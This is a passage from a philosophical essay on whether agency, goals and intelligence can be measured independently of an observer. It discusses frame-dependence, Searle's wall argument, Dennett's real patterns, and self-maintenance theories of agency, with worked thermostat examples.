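In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame, a set of commitments that they call arbitrary. They use four conditions for agency, based largely on the three in Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's *Defining Agency* (2009). An agent must be separate from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. Abel and colleagues argue that an observer must make a choice to apply each condition.

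They illustrate the boundary with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. The stick may be part of what acts and observes, or just another object, depending on the activity. They illustrate the source of action by contrasting a bird flapping its wings with a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it. The formal test they cite, by Kenton and colleagues, gives different answers for different lists of variables, even though the difference between the two cases seems obvious.

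Goals are the most troublesome condition, because any behaviour satisfies some goal, and an observer needs a further principle to rule out the trivial ones. Whether a system adapts also depends on what we count as adaptation. Suppose a program always responds to the same input with the same action. If any change in output counts, the program adapts, because its output varies with its input. But we could also say that it follows a fixed rule and so doesn't adapt.

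These arguments show that observers have to choose a frame, but not that the choice is arbitrary. Kenton and colleagues showed that treating only the critic in a learning program as an agent leads to wrong conclusions about the program, which is a reason to reject that frame. Abel and colleagues themselves ask which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and suggest predictive power as a candidate. If that principle is defensible, a frame that predicts badly is worse. Perhaps by "arbitrary" they mean only that the system alone does not determine the choice, which is a much weaker claim.

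They call their argument purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames and a formal proof to future work. They also leave open whether intelligence requires agency, so their conclusion may not apply to every definition of intelligence. It largely applies to Gershenson's, which requires an agent with a boundary and goals. Adaptation is the exception, because a system that follows a fixed rule can still raise its σ.

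### What a measure of goal-directedness measures

Rajcic and Søgaard similarly argue that anyone who follows Dennett in ascribing goals when doing so is useful has given up on measuring goal-directedness objectively, because several ascriptions may work equally well in different contexts. A measurement then shows only how well a model fits a system, and researchers who look for intentional behaviour "will of course find instances of it".

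That last remark is too strong, because such tests can come out negative, as Orseau and colleagues' test did for the triangle that ran in circles. How well a model fits a system is also a fact that other researchers can check. Rajcic and Søgaard ask researchers to state their modelling assumptions prominently and to use the methods only where appropriate, but they do not reject the measures. Their argument therefore supports the claim that observers choose the question, but it is compatible with the answers being facts.

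They also give a reason to doubt that goals are always inside the system. A mouse may learn to search for cheese while aware only that it is looking for something yellow. An astronaut on her way to the Evening Star is on her way to Venus, whether or not she knows they are the same. Someone who could read every state of her brain would still need to know some astronomy to work out that she was going to Venus.

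### Symbols in a wall

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), the philosopher John Searle raises an objection that seems to threaten the requirement that an agent transform information. He notes that the standard definition of a computer refers to 0s and 1s, but physics contains neither, so somebody has to treat voltages or the positions of cogs as digits. Searle calls such features observer-relative and contrasts them with intrinsic ones, such as hearts pumping blood and leaves performing photosynthesis.

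Searle argues that everything is a computer on the standard definition of computation. On that definition, the wall behind him would have been running the early word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996) distinguishes this argument from his better-known one, that symbols alone do not give a machine any understanding of what they mean. In the wall argument, he questions whether the machine has symbols at all. If he is right, an observer could apparently find as much information processing in a wall as in a brain.

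But somebody can match the wall with WordStar only by picking out a pattern of molecules afterwards, much as one can fit a goal to a losing chess player's moves. We can't learn from the match what the wall would have done if somebody had pressed a different key. The scrambling test checks whether what a system does depends on its input. If an observer feeds a thermostat's sensor the temperatures from another night, the thermostat switches at the wrong times and the room gets cold, whether or not anybody calls the switch positions symbols.

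Searle makes a similar distinction. He notes that we classify thermostats and carburettors by their physical effects, which is why nobody claims they could make a carburettor out of pigeons. He also accepts that a stricter definition of computation, which required causal links between a program's states, would probably exclude the wall. He still insists that nothing is a symbol until someone interprets it, but even if that is true, the scrambling test needs only the causal links.

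### Patterns that anyone can use

A feature may depend on a description and still be real. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) treats a pattern as real if using it makes a description of the data shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern. On this view, goals and beliefs resemble centres of gravity, which nobody can find by taking an object apart but which help predict what the object will do.

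In an invented example, a thermostat's switch is on for 500 of 1,000 minutes, in no obvious order. Recording its position each minute takes 1,000 bits. Someone who has the temperature record could instead write "on whenever the room is below 20 °C" and list the exceptions. If the rule takes 20 bits and is wrong in 10 per cent of minutes, the exceptions take about 469 bits, for a total of about 489. The rule "on in even-numbered minutes" would save nothing. These totals are the same for the tenant, the landlord and the repairman, whatever each wants from the thermostat.

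*Dennett y el realismo fisicista* describes how Dennett used this idea to answer the philosopher Robert Nozick. Dennett argued that an alien that could calculate every local physical cause, but never thought of people as having goals, would still miss something real. For example, it might predict every movement of a hand and a pen without noticing that a letter and a phone call were both orders for the same shares.

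Two patterns can also do about equally well. Suppose a longer rule, which accounts for the quirks of the thermostat's relay, takes 400 bits and is wrong in only 1 per cent of minutes. The exceptions take 81 bits, for a total of 481. One observer might prefer the simple rule with many exceptions and another the complicated rule with few. Dennett holds that when two interpretations of a system predict its behaviour equally well, there is no deeper fact about which is correct. The choice between these two rules is therefore largely up to the observer, though both are far better than the rule about even-numbered minutes.

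An observer cannot work out what to score from a pattern, even one that predicts very well. The same switching record also predicts how much gas the boiler burns, and the observer cannot learn from it whether comfort or the gas bill matters more.

### The comparison with velocity

The term "reference frame" comes from physics, where velocity is relative but easy to measure. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second on a train travelling at 30, her velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the carriage and 31 relative to the track. Neither is her true velocity, but both are matters of fact, so a property can be relative to a frame without being subjective.

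The comparison is less helpful when two observers use different frames. Someone on the platform who knows the train's speed can convert the passenger's velocity relative to the train into her velocity relative to the platform by adding 30. Both observers also agree on how much faster she walks than another passenger. Abel and colleagues give no such conversion rule for agency, and there is no general one for σ. On the January night described earlier, the thermostat contributed 0 when the boundary was around the box, and the thermostat and boiler together contributed 0.8. No formula converts one number into the other, so the observer has to find out what would have happened in the house without the boiler.

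The choice of frame is also closer to arbitrary for velocity than for intelligence. The laws of mechanics work equally well in any frame that moves steadily, while some frames for agency give wrong predictions. But the choice matters less for velocity, because it is easy to convert a velocity from one frame to another.

Some of the observer's choices, such as the weights of the test situations, do let others convert her results to a different choice. If she publishes the temperature for every minute, anyone can also recalculate the results with a tolerance of two degrees instead of one.

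### Whose satisfaction it is

In his 2005 methodology, Gershenson treated σ as a property of the agents, but in *Intelligence as Information Processing* an external observer defines it. The difference matters when the observer and the agent disagree, as when an observer scores the chess player on winning although she gave away her queen to keep a child interested. If σ belongs to her, the observer is mistaken about her, but if the observer defines σ, he has only used a different standard from hers.

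The earlier paper is closer to the later one than this contrast suggests. In it, Gershenson already lets the levels of description change with the observer's interests. A cell may be an element of a bacterial colony or a system of interacting genes. When he applied the method to traffic, he also chose the cars' goal himself, much as a programmer chooses a fitness function.

The two accounts are compatible if the observer chooses which goal to score and the agent's situation determines how far that goal is fulfilled. Similarly, a doctor chooses to measure blood pressure instead of weight, but the patient's body determines the reading. With people, and probably with many animals, we can also ask whether the chosen goal is the agent's own. If it isn't, the observer should report a score for each goal, perhaps 0 for winning the game and 1 for entertaining the child.

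Some animals may even have something like σ in the brain. Rajcic and Søgaard describe research that found a neural code in mice for how far the animal had progressed through a task. The code followed the general structure of the task and did not require the mouse to represent a particular goal, so an observer could not tell from the code alone what the mouse wanted.

### Goals that belong to the system

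If a system has some goals regardless of what anyone thinks of it, an observer would not have to choose them. Gershenson offers one candidate in *Intelligence as Information Processing*, where he describes every goal as a form of information propagation. An observer could then, in principle, count copies of the information instead of guessing what the system wants.

The count gives odd results, however. A mule that cleverly avoids traps can still hardly ever have offspring, while a chain letter may spread to millions of people. An observer also has to decide whose information is spreading. If a thermostat works well, its manufacturer may make thousands more, and it is unclear whether this spreads the thermostat's information or the firm's. Gershenson claims only that goals "can be described" this way. With a broad enough notion of information, that is probably true of any goal, so the claim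 does not help identify which goals a system has.

Barandiaran and colleagues look for goals in self-maintenance. A living cell is a network of interdependent processes, each of which would run down by itself. The network produces the membrane that separates the cell from its surroundings, and it needs certain conditions to continue. The cell's boundary and its most basic goal therefore come from its own organisation. This also gives a clear sense in which a bacterium can fail, for example by not reaching food, while a planet cannot fail to follow the laws of nature.

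They require an agent to act and to have a goal of its own. A kitten warmed by its mother has its needs served, but the mother is the one acting. A person with Parkinson's disease produces her own tremors, but they serve no goal of hers. A bacterium that swims towards food to keep its metabolism going meets every condition.

Barandiaran and colleagues also argue that an observer cannot be what makes something an individual. The observer is an agent too, so she would need another observer to single her out, and so on without end. This argument works against the view that being an individual consists in being singled out by someone. But Gershenson's definition only requires that an observer exist and describe the system, which she can do even if nobody has singled her out.

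Self-maintenance also leaves the observer with choices. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that networks other than metabolism, including habits, can maintain themselves, and several such networks can overlap in one body. A smoker's habit may maintain itself while it damages her lungs, so whether another cigarette counts as a success depends on whether the observer is assessing the habit or the body. They also concede that the modeller often chooses whether a change in a mathematical model counts as the system regulating its surroundings or just interacting with them.

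They think people usually call a robot an agent only because its parts hold together and a designer finds its performance useful, and that a program optimising a function somebody else has fixed is not a model of agency at all. However, they regard life as sufficient for agency but not necessary. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, notes that their conditions do not mention being alive, and argues that the approach can show that some groups, and some combinations of humans and machines, are autonomous agents.

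### Gershenson's later view of agency

Gershenson has since moved towards this view. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) propose a theory of biological agency in which a system must produce and repair the structures that sustain it, and use its own internal organisation to act in light of what may happen next. They object to calling something an agent whenever an observer can identify a state that it prefers, because this ignores whether the system or its user supplied the goal.

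For López-Díaz and Gershenson, a thermostat is not an agent because people supply its sensor, switch and standard of success. A language model on its own is not one either, because it does not make or maintain its hardware, power supply or training. They do not rule out artificial agents. A language model could become part of a larger machine that repaired itself, but the agent would be the whole machine. They leave open whether xenobots, small organisms built from living cells, are agents until someone tests how much of their organisation they produce themselves.

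One of their proposed measures is the Semantic Closure Index. It covers a system's "interpreters", the parts that link what it senses to what it does:

SCI = Σ W(i) × internal(i) × functional(i) / Σ W(i)

W(i) is how much part i matters to keeping the system going. The term internal(i) is 1 if processes inside the system make or maintain the part, and functional(i) is 1 if disturbing the part disrupts the link between sensing and acting. Otherwise each is 0. A robot that can rebuild one of its four equally important sensors but depends on people for the other three scores 0.25. A thermostat scores 0. But if an observer draws the system's boundary to include the factory that makes the thermostat's parts and the repairman who replaces them, the same sensor and switch score 1.

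López-Díaz and Gershenson accept dependence on an observer. Their criteria "remain perspectival", they write, because an investigator has to choose the variables, the timescale and the boundary. They call their position constrained realism, meaning that an observer builds the model but the real relations within the system limit which models are adequate. Nobody has yet tested the theory experimentally, but this position fits the arguments about frames better than either the claim that goals exist independently of an observer or the claim that any choice is as good as another.

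Their theory gives a good reason to deny that thermostats are agents in the biological sense, but less reason to deny that a system with a borrowed goal can be intelligent. They suggest measuring biological intelligence by how efficiently a system gains skill while preserving its own viability. This measure is sensible for a bird but not for a space probe whose makers want it to crash into an asteroid. The probe's goal comes entirely from its makers, who still need to know how well it uses its camera to steer.

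In *Intelligence as Information Processing*, Gershenson includes robots among the systems that show intelligence without brains, although he says that people fix in advance what a program's information means. If "agent" in his definition had the 2026 meaning, ordinary robots and computers would no longer qualify. The definition could no longer be used to compare brains, swarms and computers, which was its original purpose.

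### A verdict that someone else can repeat

An observer who assigns a goal should therefore say where it came from and state her other choices. López-Díaz and Gershenson similarly recommend that an investigator using their tests first state the phenomenon, scale, period, variables and proposed boundary, and later repeat the analysis with other plausible choices. They want the result to be a profile of the evidence instead of a yes or no without context.

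The table shows what a report on a thermostat might contain, with invented figures.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Boundary and scale | The box on the wall, without the boiler, over whole nights |
| Variables | Room temperature, sensor reading, switch position and gas use, every minute |
| Goal and its source | Hold the living room at 20 °C, the owner's setting |
| Evidence that the system pursues it | When the owner changes the setting, the switching changes to match |
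| Score | Share of hours within a degree of the setting, from 0 to 1 |
| Baseline | With the box removed and the boiler off, σ is 0.1; with the box, it is 0.9 |
| Information test | With sensor readings from another night, σ falls to 0.4 |
| Situations and weights | Twenty January nights with the windows shut, all weighted equally |
| Cost | 100 megajoules of gas a night; other costs not counted |
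| Other choices tried | If the boiler runs continuously without the box, the box adds nothing |

A second observer can repeat this with the same box in the same house. If she makes the same choices and gets a σ of 0.6, the two observers disagree about a fact, and one of them may find a draught or a faulty thermometer. If she cares more about the gas bill than about the temperature, she can calculate a different score from the same records, and both observers may be right.
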